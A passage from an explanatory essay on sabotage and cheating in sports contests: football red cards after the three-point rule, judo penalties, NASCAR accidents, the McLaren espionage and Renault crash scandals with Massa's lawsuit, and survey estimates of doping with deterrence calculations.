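| Winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| All | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Dismissals changed where the stakes had changed, nearly doubling among teams that were ahead and falling among teams that were behind. The pattern remained after del Corral and colleagues controlled for the time of the offence, the goal difference, local rivalries and the identity of the teams and referees. In any given minute of the first season, a winning team was 0.05 percentage points less likely than a level team to have a player sent off, but in the second season it was 0.04 points more likely. When the researchers left out the score, they found no significant change between the seasons, because the increase among leading teams and the decrease among trailing teams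 offset each other.

Dismissals also became more frequent in the last ten minutes, whatever the score. A red card leaves a team a man short for 85 minutes if it comes in the fifth minute, but for only five if it comes in the 85th, so the expected punishment for the same foul shrinks as the match goes on. When the score is close, the next goal also becomes more likely to be the last.

The percentages make this evidence look stronger than it is. Dismissals among winning teams rose from roughly 27 in the first season's 380 matches to roughly 60 in the second season's 462. The study has no second competition as a control, and stricter refereeing in 1995/96 could have raised the total, although it would not explain why losing teams had fewer players sent off. The reported statistical significance deserves little weight because the study treats each season as one independent block when calculating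 margins of error, and two blocks are too few for that method to be reliable.

Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared 1994/95 with 1998/99 to give teams time to adapt, but in 1998 FIFA also made a tackle from behind punishable by dismissal. Del Corral and colleagues reasonably objected that the later season mixed the effects of the two rules, so they used adjacent seasons instead. Their objection is much weaker if the tackling rule applied equally in the second competition, because difference-in-differences would then remove its effect along with the general trend.

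### Other leagues, other results

Csató and Winkelmann (2025) review the research in *Encouraging offensive play* and show that studies of other countries disagree about whether the third point produced more goals or fewer draws. In 2010, Giancarlo Moschini tested a model of the game on data from 35 countries and found that goals had increased and draws had decreased. Alexander Dilger and Hannah Geyer compared German league and cup matches and also found fewer draws. But Hon and Parinduri used a different method to study the German league and found no evidence that matches had become more decisive or produced more goals. Sharma found no significant effect on goals in England.

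Moschini's result conflicts with the Spanish finding on goals, but sabotage may still have risen in the countries he studied. Extra attacks may have outweighed extra fouls in most of those countries and only matched them in Spain. Goals alone cannot show whether sabotage rose, because the number of goals can stay the same when attack and sabotage both rise sharply.

Strong and weak teams may also react in opposite ways. In Portugal, Guedes and Machado found that favourites scored more goals after the reform, while underdogs defended more and scored fewer. The reform's average effect in a league would then depend on how unequal its teams are. One possible reason for the underdogs' caution comes from a model by Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo, in which a more valuable win can make teams defend early in the match and wait until late to attack, when the opponent has little time to reply.

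Draws can become rarer even when the points for wins and draws stay the same. In 2024 the Champions League, Europe's main club competition, replaced its groups of four with a single table of 36 teams. Draws fell from an average of 23 per cent over the previous 21 seasons to 15 per cent over the next two. Csató and Winkelmann simulated both formats to see how a goal at 0–0 affected a team's chance of finishing high enough to advance. The new format rewarded attacking more strongly. About half of the increase came from moving the qualifying places and half from the single table. The simulations don't cover the incentive to foul, but they show why points are an imperfect measure of the prize, since teams care about where they finish.

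### Harsher penalties and more referees

An organiser who wants to keep a large prize can instead punish sabotage more heavily. The 1998 rule did this for one offence, the tackle from behind. According to del Corral and colleagues, Robert Witt studied the rule's effect in English football and found more yellow cards but no increase in red cards. If players had kept tackling from behind as often, strict referees would have sent more of them off, so players seem to have switched to fouls that earned only a caution.

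The worked example has only one kind of sabotage, so this displacement from one offence to another does not happen there. Even with two kinds, a heavier penalty for one would leave the other unchanged if their costs and effects were independent. Displacement occurs when one kind can substitute for the other. Hacking down a forward and pulling his shirt can both stop him, so a defender who is deterred from the first can do the second instead.

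The rule may still have been worthwhile, because a shirt pull is less likely than a tackle from behind to break a leg. But anyone who judged the rule by those tackles alone would overestimate how much sabotage it prevented. Another possible explanation for the totals is that referees thought dismissal too harsh for some tackles and showed a yellow card where the new rule required a red.

Organisers can also raise the chance of detection by adding officials. Palacios-Huerta describes a case from American basketball, where a third referee was added in 1978. Robert McCormick and Robert Tollison found that fouls called fell by more than 30 per cent. The extra referee should have caught more fouls if players had behaved as before, so they must have committed fewer. The National Hockey League tried an extra referee in a random subset of games, but recorded fouls apparently did not fall.

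The hockey result leaves open whether the extra referee deterred any fouls. Suppose players commit 100 fouls and the referees notice half, so 50 are recorded. If another referee raises the share noticed to two thirds and players cut their fouls to 75, 50 are still recorded. A falling count after an increase in monitoring is good evidence of deterrence, but a steady count could mean either that players are committing fewer fouls or that the new referee notices nothing extra.

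### A free first penalty in judo

Judo provides a direct test of what happens when the penalty for sabotage falls. A regular fight lasts up to five minutes. A perfect throw, or holding an opponent down for 25 seconds, scores an *ippon* and wins at once. Less complete techniques score, in descending order, a *waza-ari*, a *yuko* or, until the end of 2008, a *koka*. Two waza-ari also make an ippon, but otherwise no number of lower scores can outweigh one higher score.

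Referees give a *shido*, a minor penalty, for offences such as bending back an opponent's finger, kicking his hand to break his grip or taking an overly defensive posture. Each shido used to give the other fighter a score. When the International Judo Federation abolished the koka, the smallest score, on 1 January 2009, the first shido became a warning that gave the opponent no score.

| Shido against a fighter | Opponent's score in 2007 | Opponent's score in 2009 |
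|---|---|---|
| First | Koka | None |
| Second | Yuko | Yuko |
| Third | Waza-ari | Waza-ari |
| Fourth | Ippon | Ippon |

*Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Natural Experiment* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) compares the last world championship under the old rules (Rio de Janeiro, 2007) with the first under the new ones (Rotterdam, 2009). Its data include the exact time of every score and penalty in 1,422 fights, with the two fighters in each fight counted separately.

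| Measure | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters with no shido | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| Fighters with one shido | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| Fighters with two or more shido | 10.0% | 30.3% |
| Average number of shido per fighter | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Average time to a fighter's first shido, if any | 138.9 seconds | 107.4 seconds |
| Fights decided by shido | 10.6% | 17.3% |

Sabotage more than doubled when the first offence was no longer punished. Many fighters still received no shido, partly because about 60 per cent of all fights ended early with an ippon, which left some fighters little time to commit an offence. In the remaining fights, the share of fighters without a shido fell from 49.6 to 23.3 per cent.

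Fighters seem to have weighed the punishment when deciding whether to foul, because similar shares stayed within the unpunished limit before and after it was raised. In 2007, when every foul was punished, 66.3 per cent of fighters committed none. In 2009, when the first foul went unpunished, 69.7 per cent committed no more than one. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

Most of the increase was in fighters with two or more shidos, which does not fit that picture so well. If fighters had merely taken advantage of a first shido that gave the opponent no score, the share with exactly one would have risen sharply and the share with two or more would have stayed the same. The penalty for the second shido had, if anything, become harsher. In 2007 it replaced an opponent's koka with a yuko, while in 2009 it gave a yuko to an opponent who had received nothing for the first.

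Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters used the unpenalised first offence as soon as they were in difficulty, earlier than they would have risked a penalty before. This left more time in the fight when they might feel they needed to commit another. If so, forgiving first offences can also increase the number of later offences that still carry a penalty.

### Fighters or referees

Referees may also have changed their behaviour. A shido that gives the opponent a score can decide a close fight, so a referee may hesitate to award it. A warning that gives the opponent no score is easier to issue. If referees had begun to penalise the same conduct sooner, there would be more shido, and the first would come earlier in the fight. More fighters would then reach two or three. Balafoutas and colleagues found all of this, so their results could reflect a change in fighting, in refereeing, or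 in both.

Referees in other sports do respond to circumstances. Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast found that Spanish football referees added more time at the end of close matches when the home team was behind. A better test in judo would have independent judges count the offences in recordings of both championships, without knowing the referees' decisions.

The judo study also lacks a control group, such as a championship in 2009 that still used the old rules. Balafoutas and colleagues partly made up for this by collecting figures for the world championships back to 1995. Between 2003 and 2007, shido had become rarer and the first one had come later in the fight, so a long upward trend cannot explain the jump in 2009. Another change that year could.

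One possible explanation is part of the reform itself. Without the koka, the weakest successful throws no longer scored, so fighters had less to gain from a modest attack as well as less to lose from a first offence. The federation also reduced the number of fighters who got a second chance after losing, but the results were much the same when Balafoutas and colleagues applied the later format to the 2007 data.

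Shido are also an imperfect measure of sabotage. Referees give them for bending back an opponent's finger, which clearly hinders the opponent, but also for a lack of fighting spirit and for leaving the contest area. A fighter may leave deliberately to deny the other an attack, or because of exhaustion or a mistake. Counting every shido as sabotage probably overstates the level of sabotage, and would also overstate the increase if referees became stricter mainly about passivity.

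The reform seems to have made judo a little worse for spectators. Scores from attacks, excluding koka, fell from 1.31 to 1.21 per fight, and the share of fights decided by such scores fell from 79.6 to 75.1 per cent. In 2011, about 80 of the 115 spectators surveyed at a tournament in Amsterdam rated statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The statement about wanting to see as many shido as possible averaged 1.47, and the one about being happy when a fight ends in an ippon averaged 4.55.

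These answers show that spectators prefer attacks to penalties, which is unsurprising, but the survey did not include a comparison of the old rules with the new. The attendance figures from Spanish football are better evidence of harm to spectators because they reflect people's decisions about whether to pay for a ticket.

### Favourites, underdogs and close contests

Weaker judo fighters committed more shido than stronger ones, and fighters committed more against highly ranked opponents. Both relationships were weak, with correlations of 0.15 for the opponent's rank and −0.04 for the fighter's own. Balafoutas and colleagues found no sign that strong and weak fighters, or men and women, responded differently to the free penalty.

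This result fits the theory that saboteurs target the strongest rival, but it does not test their choice of victim, because a fighter has only one opponent at a time and cannot choose which one. A strong opponent also attacks more, which creates more occasions for illegal defence. The opponent's ranking may therefore affect a fighter's need for sabotage as much as the motive.

Deutscher, Frick and colleagues (2013), in *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants*, similarly found that favourites in German football won more of their tackles fairly and underdogs committed more fouls. The score can reverse this pattern. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants*, a study of European football, found that favourites who are losing badly increase their unsporting behaviour more than losing underdogs do. A team's strength before the match therefore only partly predicts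 who will foul.

The same study found the most yellow cards when one goal separated the teams. Dismissals in Spain also generally became less likely as the goal difference grew. This may be because *g*, the effect of one extra unit of performance on the chance of winning in the worked example, is greatest when the rivals are level. Suppose the difference in luck between them follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 units, which makes *g* about 0.01 for equal rivals. With a prize gap of 200 and the other numbers unchanged, an advantage in ability has the following effect.

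| Stronger rival's advantage | *g* | Effort by each rival | Sabotage by each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.0060 | 1.2 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.0013 | 0.3 | 0 |

A wide gap between the rivals discourages both kinds of effort, but sabotage stops first because it carries a penalty. The two rivals still sabotage each other equally, so this version does not explain why underdogs foul more. Explaining that would require a further assumption, such as that a more skilful opponent makes more attacks worth stopping.

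Organisers often try to make contests closer. In a handicap horse race, officials assign more weight to the better horses so that the weaker ones have a chance. Brown and Chowdhury (2014) found that levelling the field in British racing increased interference between the runners. Handicapping may make a race more exciting and give every jockey a reason to try, but it also gives more of them a reason to obstruct someone. In the table's example, stopping sabotage takes an expected penalty of about 0.3 per unit when one rival has an advantage of 80, and 2 per unit when the rivals are level.

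## Motor racing: prize money, stolen designs and a staged crash

NASCAR, which runs stock-car racing in the United States, works to keep its cars evenly matched because close races excite fans. Drivers fighting for position at high speed can crash, and race officials record every accident. Researchers have used these records to study whether larger prizes make drivers faster, more dangerous or both.

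### Prize gaps, speed and accidents

Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 28 NASCAR races from 1990 and the 44 drivers who entered at least five of them. They measured the prize gap as the difference between the average winnings of the top 20 finishers and that of everyone behind them. This gap was about $11,400 in a typical race. They scored performance by multiplying a driver's finishing position by a factor that was higher in slower races, so a lower score meant a better performance.

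Each extra $1,000 in the gap improved the score by about 1.1 points, against an average score of 28. Almost all of the improvement came at below-average gaps, where each extra $1,000 improved the score by 4.8 points. At above-average gaps, the improvement was less than 0.1 points and could be due to chance. Becker and Huselid also followed 24 teams in IMSA, another American series, in races that lasted a fixed time. In those races, each extra $1,000 was associated with an increase in speed of about 1.9 miles per hour.

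These estimates may partly reflect differences between tracks. Drivers in one race cannot all finish higher at once, so much of the NASCAR improvement must come from faster races, and some tracks are faster than others. Becker and Huselid accounted for the length of a NASCAR lap but had no measure of the curves on IMSA's road courses. If faster tracks also offered more prize money, the same pattern could appear without any extra effort.

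They measured danger by counting caution laps, which drivers must complete at reduced speed and without overtaking while officials clear the track. The NASCAR races averaged nearly 40. The prize gap made no difference over the whole range of prizes. But when the gap was more than one standard deviation above the average, or roughly $14,200, each extra $1,000 added about 4.5 caution laps. Below that level, each extra $1,000 removed about 5.5.

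There is little evidence for the first of those two figures. Only three races had gaps above $13,000, and the effect shrinks considerably when Daytona, the richest race of the season, is added to the sample. Becker and Huselid advise readers to interpret the result "very cautiously".

Even a solid link between prizes and crashes would not show that drivers sabotage one another. Deliberately pushing a rival into the wall is sabotage, but taking a bend too fast is closer to cutting corners on safety, and it usually ruins the driver's own race first. Both cause caution laps, and a count of those laps does not distinguish between them.

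Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament*, modelled the probability that a driver would crash in NASCAR's top series between 1990 and 2003. Drivers crashed more often when rivals just below them in the standings threatened to overtake them. This pressure from below had a stronger effect than closeness to the drivers above, and its effect was strongest when the standings were fairly stable. A driver trying to climb the standings by wrecking rivals would presumably target those just ahead, so the result looks more like risky defence of a position than sabotage. However, blocking a car that is trying to pass can also be interference.

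High stakes also seem to bring more accidents. *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style* (Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski, 2012) found more accidents in NASCAR's playoff races than in its other races. According to a summary by the organisational researcher Henrich Greve, Formula One drivers of similar age collide especially often when they have similar status, or when they are high in the standings near the end of the season. A collision, unlike some accidents, always involves a rival, but it does not show what either driver intended.

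### Ferrari's secrets at McLaren

Formula One teams design their own cars, so the sport is also an engineering contest. Races award points towards two world championships, one for drivers and one for teams, which the sport calls constructors.

In 2007 Nigel Stepney, a Ferrari employee and its former chief mechanic, passed confidential information to Mike Coughlan, the chief designer of the rival team McLaren. A search of Coughlan's home found about 780 pages of Ferrari documents. Stepney leaked much more than these documents, according to the decision of the FIA (2007), the governing body of world motor sport. Italian police counted at least 288 text messages and 35 telephone calls between the two men in under four months, and contact was more frequent around tests and races.

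Some of this information reached McLaren's drivers. On 21 March the test driver, Pedro de la Rosa, asked Coughlan for the weight distribution of Ferrari's car so that he could try it in the simulator. Four days later de la Rosa e-mailed the figure, correct to two decimal places, to Fernando Alonso, one of McLaren's race drivers. Their messages also discussed the gas that Ferrari used to keep its tyres cool, and Coughlan gave de la Rosa a description of Ferrari's braking system. Stepney had even revealed the lap on which a Ferrari driver planned to pit in Australia, though he was wrong by one lap. A team that knows when a rival will pit can plan its own race accordingly, so this leak could have hurt Ferrari directly.

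| Date in 2007 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Stepney is already sending Coughlan information |
| 24 June | Ferrari receives a tip that somebody may be using its secrets |
| 3 July | The search finds the dossier, and Ferrari writes to the FIA |
| 26 July | The FIA finds McLaren in breach but imposes no penalty |
| 30 August | The FIA's president offers McLaren's drivers immunity |
| 13 September | The FIA fines McLaren and excludes it from the constructors' championship |

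The tip came about three months after the leak began, and the punishment followed 81 days later. Before the tip, the FIA's supervision of the cars and races had not exposed the leak. Coughlan had told his superior at McLaren that Stepney was trying to pass him secrets, and the team put up a firewall to block further messages. When Coughlan later produced photographs he should not have had, the same superior advised him to destroy them. McLaren did not report either episode to the FIA at the time.

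At the first hearing, McLaren blamed a single rogue employee, and the FIA found too little evidence that anyone had used the information. The FIA then learned of alleged e-mails between the drivers and offered immunity in return for them. The e-mails showed that Ferrari's secrets had spread within McLaren and that some staff meant to test them. De la Rosa said the team never tried Ferrari's weight distribution or tyre gas. The FIA had no evidence that McLaren had copied a complete Ferrari design, but it inferred that Coughlan's knowledge must have influenced his work. It concluded that McLaren had gained some advantage, which might remain impossible to quantify.

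McLaren argued that the FIA could not punish it without proof beyond reasonable doubt that it had used the information and gained from it. The FIA replied that possession was enough. Without that rule, the FIA would have struggled to punish this kind of espionage, because a designer who has seen a rival's drawings can avoid dead ends and choose better projects without copying any part that an inspector could find.

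### The crash in Singapore

By September 2008 Alonso was driving for Renault, which was joint fourth in the constructors' championship. A fuel-pump problem left him 15th on the starting grid in Singapore. Renault gave him little fuel, so he had to stop early, and he left the pits on lap 12 in last place. Two laps later his teammate, Nelson Piquet Jr, deliberately crashed.

The plan relied on the safety car, which leads the field slowly round the track after an accident. Piquet said that Pat Symonds, Renault's engineering director, had chosen a corner that cranes could not reach quickly, so that officials would have to send out the safety car. This let Alonso, who had already made his pit stop, catch up with the other cars. Under the rules of the time, drivers could not stop for fuel until the whole field had lined up behind the safety car. When most of the others then went into the pits,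 Alonso rose to fifth place. The cars ahead of him still had a long stop to make or a penalty to serve, and he won the race.

Piquet hit nobody, but the crash was sabotage as well as cheating because it destroyed the advantage of drivers who had not yet made a pit stop. Alonso's 28 points left him well behind the championship leaders, so Renault was trying to win a single race rather than the title. Piquet wanted a contract for 2009. The FIA's *Full detailed WMSC 'Singapore-gate' verdict* (2009) accepted that Alonso knew nothing of the plan.

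| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 September 2008 | Piquet crashes, and rumours that he did it on purpose begin at once |
| 2 November 2008 | Piquet's father speaks privately to the FIA's race director |
| July 2009 | Renault ends Piquet's contract, and his father contacts the FIA again |
| 30 July 2009 | Piquet gives the FIA a sworn statement |
| 21 September 2009 | The FIA punishes Renault and two of its managers |

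Formula One cars are recorded more closely than most workplaces. Instruments on Piquet's car showed him pressing the throttle fully down while the wheels were spinning, when a driver would normally ease off, and in recorded radio messages he repeatedly asked which lap he was on. The FIA opened no investigation in 2008, and the stewards who examined the throttle data a year later said it would not have been conclusive alone. The recordings became useful once an insider explained what they showed.

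Another employee, whom the FIA called Witness X, had heard about the idea the day before the race and objected to it. Renault had a whistleblowing procedure, but Symonds and the team principal, Flavio Briatore, were at the top of it, and both were involved in the plan. Witness X's evidence later confirmed Briatore's part in it, which Briatore denied.

The FIA called the offence one of "unparalleled severity" and said it deserved permanent disqualification. It suspended the disqualification, which would take effect only if Renault committed a comparable offence by the end of 2011. Renault received no fine (Los Angeles Times, 2009), but it agreed to pay the costs of the investigation and contribute to safety work. The FIA barred Briatore from its events indefinitely and Symonds for five years, while Piquet had immunity.

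A Paris court overturned the bans on the two managers in January 2010, but under a settlement with the FIA that April, both men agreed to stay out of Formula One until the end of 2012.

### Felipe Massa's lawsuit

Felipe Massa of Ferrari was leading in Singapore when Piquet crashed. During the safety-car period, Massa made a pit stop and drove off with the fuel hose still attached. He finished 13th and scored no points, while Lewis Hamilton of McLaren came third and earned six. Hamilton won the drivers' championship that year with 98 points to Massa's 97.

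Hamilton had no part in the plan but may have gained more from it than Renault did. Konrad's theory predicts that bystanders share the benefit of sabotage, but here Hamilton benefited in a different contest from the one the saboteurs were trying to win. How much the crash was to blame for Massa's loss is debatable, since his own team made the mistake with the hose.

Massa is suing the people who ran the sport, not Renault. Bernie Ecclestone, who headed Formula One's commercial business in 2008, reportedly said in an interview published in March 2023 that he and the FIA's president, Max Mosley, had learned the truth about the crash during the 2008 season. He said they had kept quiet to spare the sport a scandal, and that a timely investigation would probably have led to the race being annulled and Massa becoming champion. *Massa wins legal costs ruling against FIA and F1* (Waterworth, 2026)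 reports that Ecclestone later said his words had been mistranslated.

Massa sued Ecclestone, the FIA and Formula One Management in March 2024. He is claiming £64 million, which the law firm HCR Law says represents the higher salary, sponsorship and other income he would have received as champion. In November 2025 the High Court judge Robert Jay (2025), in *Felipe Massa v Formula One and others*, let part of the claim continue. Jay had to assume for that ruling that Massa's version of the disputed facts was true, so no court has yet decided whether anybody concealed the plot.

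The remaining claim is for unlawful means conspiracy, an agreement to harm somebody by unlawful acts. The UK Supreme Court's *Massa and others (Respondents) v Ecclestone (Appellant)* (2026) records that Jay struck out the other claims, including a request for a declaration about the championship. The defendants have appealed against his decision to keep the conspiracy claim, and the Supreme Court will hear the appeal on 2 and 3 February 2027. The case will end if they win and otherwise go to trial, as Nichol (2026) reports in *Date set for appeal in £64 million Felipe Massa court case*.

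If Massa's account is right, the chance of being caught depends partly on whether the governing body wants to catch anyone. An organiser that earns money from a sport's reputation may stay silent to avoid a scandal, even when it has the evidence.

### The penalties and the value of winning

The FIA fined McLaren $100 million, minus the money the team would have earned from its place in the constructors' championship. McLaren's total loss was therefore $100 million, however well it had done. Under forfeiture alone, a team loses more when its prize would have been larger, but the deduction removed that link.

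A team that expected a one-in-five chance of being caught and fined that much would have faced an expected penalty of $20 million, enough to deter it from stealing secrets worth less than that. That chance depends both on somebody discovering the theft and on the governing body finding enough evidence to act. McLaren had already been caught by the July hearing, but the hearing ended without a fine.

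Despite the exclusion, the drivers also kept their points and could still win the drivers' championship, which was the larger part of the reward. Massa's £64 million claim is a rough guide to what that title might be worth to a driver, although the figure is his own and no court has tested it. If stolen secrets raised a driver's chance of the title by ten percentage points, they would be worth £6.4 million to him. If he had a one-in-five chance of being caught, a personal penalty would have to be £32 million to cancel out that gain. McLaren's drivers faced no personal penalty because the FIA needed their e-mails.

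Renault received a lighter punishment than McLaren for what the FIA considered a worse offence. It kept the race win, and its suspended disqualification would take effect only if it offended again. The FIA gave it credit for admitting the charge and parting with the two managers, whereas McLaren had contested the case against it. Such leniency weakens the punishment, but it may encourage other teams to confess.

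Immunity involves the same exchange. In an invented example, three conspirators each face a fine of 100 and a 5 per cent chance of being caught, so each expects to lose 5. An offer of immunity raises the chance to 30 per cent because one of them may talk, in which case the other two are fined 100 each. The average expected loss rises to 20, which quadruples the deterrent even though one conspirator goes unpunished.

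The FIA offered Piquet immunity only in 2009, after his father had contacted it a second time. The same offer might not have worked in November 2008. His father reportedly said he had kept quiet for fear of ruining his son's career, and immunity from the FIA would not have stopped Renault from dropping Piquet.

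## Doping in athletics: how much rule-breaking tests miss

Doping, the use of banned drugs or methods, is cheating rather than sabotage, but it is useful for studying sabotage because researchers have measured it better than most other hidden rule-breaking. Nobody knows how many leaked designs or staged crashes the FIA never heard about, but researchers have estimated how many competitors in athletics dope. Comparing that estimate with the number who fail a test gives an idea of how many escape detection.

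Failed tests alone are a poor guide to how common doping is. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* that laboratories set their tests to avoid accusing innocent athletes, so some guilty ones pass, and that small doses soon become undetectable.

### Asking about doping without learning who dopes

Athletes rarely admit to doping when researchers ask them directly. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) describes a German study in which only 0.2 per cent of elite athletes did so. The estimate was 6.8 per cent among athletes who were questioned in a way that kept researchers from interpreting any individual's answers.

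The randomised-response technique, which dates from 1965, uses chance to hide what each answer means. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret et al., 2023) describes a version used at two competitions in 2011. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question, whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise the athlete answered whether they had knowingly broken anti-doping rules by using a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. This sent about two thirds of the athletes to the doping question without revealing which ones.

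Suppose 1,200 athletes take part and 440 say yes. About 400 should have answered the birthday question, and half of them, 200, should have said yes. The other 240 yes answers must come from the 800 athletes who answered the doping question, so the estimated share who doped is 240/800, or 30 per cent.

A yes raises the suspicion that an athlete has doped but does not prove it, since 200 of the 440 yes answers concern a birthday. In this example, about 68 per cent of athletes who say yes have doped, compared with 30 per cent of all athletes. An athlete who works this out may still prefer to lie.

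### Two estimates from the same events

*Doping in two elite athletics competitions assessed by randomized-response surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) used the birthday method with 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees testing across international sport, commissioned the work. The same project also tried a counting method, in which athletes read four harmless statements about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many of the five were true. Petróczi and colleagues later analysed the results of the counting method.

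The table shows both sets of estimates, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets, and the share of positive tests at each event according to the University of Tübingen.

| Measure | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Doping in the past year, birthday method | 43.6% (39.4–47.9) | 57.1% (52.4–61.8) |
| Doping in the past year, counting method | 21.2% (9.7–32.7) | 10.6% (1.8–19.4) |
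| Positive tests at the event | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Use of dietary supplements, birthday method | Not asked | 70.1% |
| Use of dietary supplements, counting method | Not asked | 8.6% |

Petróczi, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, and her colleagues argue that the birthday method may have overstated doping. In countries where many births go unrecorded, officials often enter 1 January as the date of birth. An athlete who thought of someone with that birthday would have gone to the harmless question and answered yes, and the formula would have counted some of these extra yeses as doping.

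This could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. If the true rate at the World Championships was 21.2 per cent, an estimate of 43.6 per cent would require about 22 per cent of the athletes to have thought of someone with a 1 January birthday. Athletes from Africa and Asia made up only 31 per cent of those who gave blood samples there. Some athletes may also have switched to the birthday question to avoid the one about doping. Half of all birthday answers should be yes, so switching pulls the estimate towards 50 per cent, but it cannot alone explain the estimate at the Pan-Arab Games, which was above 50. If both problems occurred, less of each would be needed to explain the gap.

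A British study gives better grounds for doubt. According to Petróczi and colleagues, James and co-authors got doping rates among club athletes of 55.4 per cent with the birthday method and 12.8 per cent with the counting method. It is hard to believe that more than half of British club athletes dope. The two methods gave similar rates for supplement use, 59.4 and 62.6 per cent, so the counting method does not always fail.

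It seems to have failed in Doha. Petróczi and colleagues found that about 37 per cent of 653 doping-control records listed supplements taken in the few days before the test. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 8.6 per cent for a whole year.

Ulrich and colleagues suggest in their 2023 reply that athletes lost count because they had to keep it in their heads. When they allowed for forgotten statements as well as lies, the same answers gave doping rates of at least 36.7 per cent in Daegu and 39.9 per cent in Doha. Their model fits the Doha answers better than Petróczi and colleagues' model does, but fits the Daegu answers worse. They also tested their 2018 estimates against various kinds of dishonest or careless answering and concluded that the true rates were at least 30 per cent in Daegu and 45 per cent in Doha.

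Blood samples provide evidence that does not depend on athletes' honesty. Faiss and colleagues compared the blood of athletes at the World Championships with the values they would expect from clean and doped athletes. They estimated that 18 per cent of endurance athletes in 2011, and 15 per cent in 2013, had manipulated their blood. Petróczi and colleagues point out that this is close to their own figure of 21.2 per cent. But these blood values are not designed to reveal drugs such as steroids, so the share using any banned drug could be much higher. The estimate is also uncertain because Faiss and colleagues had to guess how many of the 2011 athletes had come from high altitude, which changes the blood too.

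The evidence does not show whether a fifth or two fifths of the athletes in Daegu had doped, but either figure is more than 40 times the share of tests that were positive.

### The chance of a sanction

The most recent estimate of doping across competitive sport is lower than either estimate for Daegu. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, combined 34 studies that used methods of this kind. They estimated that 14.1 per cent of competitive athletes in surveys covering several sports had doped in the past year, with an interval from 8.9 to 21.1 per cent. The athletes ranged from school pupils to internationals, so a higher rate at a world championship would be consistent with this estimate. In the studies that measured whether participants followed the instructions, an average of 29 per cent had not.

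Testing still produces few positives. WADA's report for 2023 shows 1,373 positives in 238,827 tests in Olympic sports, or 0.57 per cent, according to The Sports Examiner. The *Activity Report 2024* (2025) of AFLD, France's anti-doping agency, gives a rate of 0.75 per cent for 2024. *India tops world body's doping numbers again* (Srivastava, 2025) reports that in the same year China had 43 positives in 24,214 samples (0.2 per cent) and India had 260 in 7,113 (3.6 per cent). A high rate may mean more doping or better choices about whom to test, so these figures are not a ranking of countries by honesty.

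Sagoe and colleagues put the share of tested athletes sanctioned each year at 0.6 to 0.7 per cent. Dividing 0.65 per cent by the share who dope gives a rough annual chance that a doper is punished. The last column shows how large the punishment must be, at that chance, to offset a gain of 100.

| Share of athletes who dope | Chance of a sanction in a year | Punishment needed to cancel a gain of 100 |
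|---|---|---|
| 14.1% (combined studies) | 4.6% | 2,200 |
| 21.2% (Daegu, counting method) | 3.1% | 3,300 |
| 43.6% (Daegu, birthday method) | 1.5% | 6,700 |

The necessary punishment differs by a factor of about two between the two survey methods used in Daegu, but in every row a doper's chance of being sanctioned in a given year is at most 5 per cent. Some sanctioned athletes broke the rules by accident, so the true chance for a deliberate doper may be lower. It may be higher in elite athletics, where the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Creating the Right Frameworks for Each and Every Athlete to Succeed* records 13,428 samples from 3,747 athletes in 2024, an average of more than three each.

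With a 4.6 per cent risk of a sanction each year, an athlete who dopes for ten years has a 38 per cent chance of at least one sanction, if the years are independent. They probably aren't, because an athlete who knows how to pass the tests one year is likely to know the next.

### Taking a medal back and passing it on

A governing body that strips a doper of a title can leave it vacant or give it to the next clean athlete. Cycling's governing body stripped Lance Armstrong of his seven Tour de France titles in 2012 and left them vacant. *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Curry and Mongrain, 2009) argues that the way a contest awards its prizes affects both what cheaters stand to lose and what they stand to gain. The working-paper version shows that re-awarding the prize reduces the monitoring needed to keep everyone honest.

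In a small example, two equally good athletes compete for a prize worth 100. A doped athlete always beats a clean one. Officials catch 60 per cent of dopers and take back the prize, but impose no other punishment. The table gives an athlete's average winnings.

| Athlete's choice | Rival is clean | Rival dopes, title left vacant | Rival dopes, title passes to a clean runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
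| Stay clean | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| Dope | 40 | 20 | 20 |

If officials leave the title vacant, each athlete does best by copying the other. Both may stay clean, but both will dope if each expects the other to. Re-awarding the title to the runner-up removes the reason to copy a doping rival, because a clean runner-up then has a 60 per cent chance of receiving the prize. Officials who re-award titles need to catch only slightly more than half of all dopers to make staying clean the better choice whatever the rival does, whereas those who leave titles vacant would have to catch every doper.

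Curry and Mongrain also recommend monitoring winners more closely than losers and offering prizes to non-winners. Closer monitoring of winners focuses effort where cheating is most likely to have taken a prize from someone else. Prizes for non-winners can narrow the prize gap.

Delay weakens the effect of re-awarding on both athletes' incentives. Suppose a doper collects a quarter of the prize's value in fees and sponsorship before officials take the title away. Doping against a clean rival is then worth 55 instead of 40, more than the 50 from staying clean. In this example, keeping just over a sixth of the value is enough to make doping the better choice. The clean runner-up misses the income that a champion earns straight after winning. The American hurdler Lashinda Demus finished second at the 2012 Olympics and received her gold medal only in 2024. If athletes expect to wait that long,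 the 60 in the table overstates what re-awarding is worth to them.

### Larger rewards and doping

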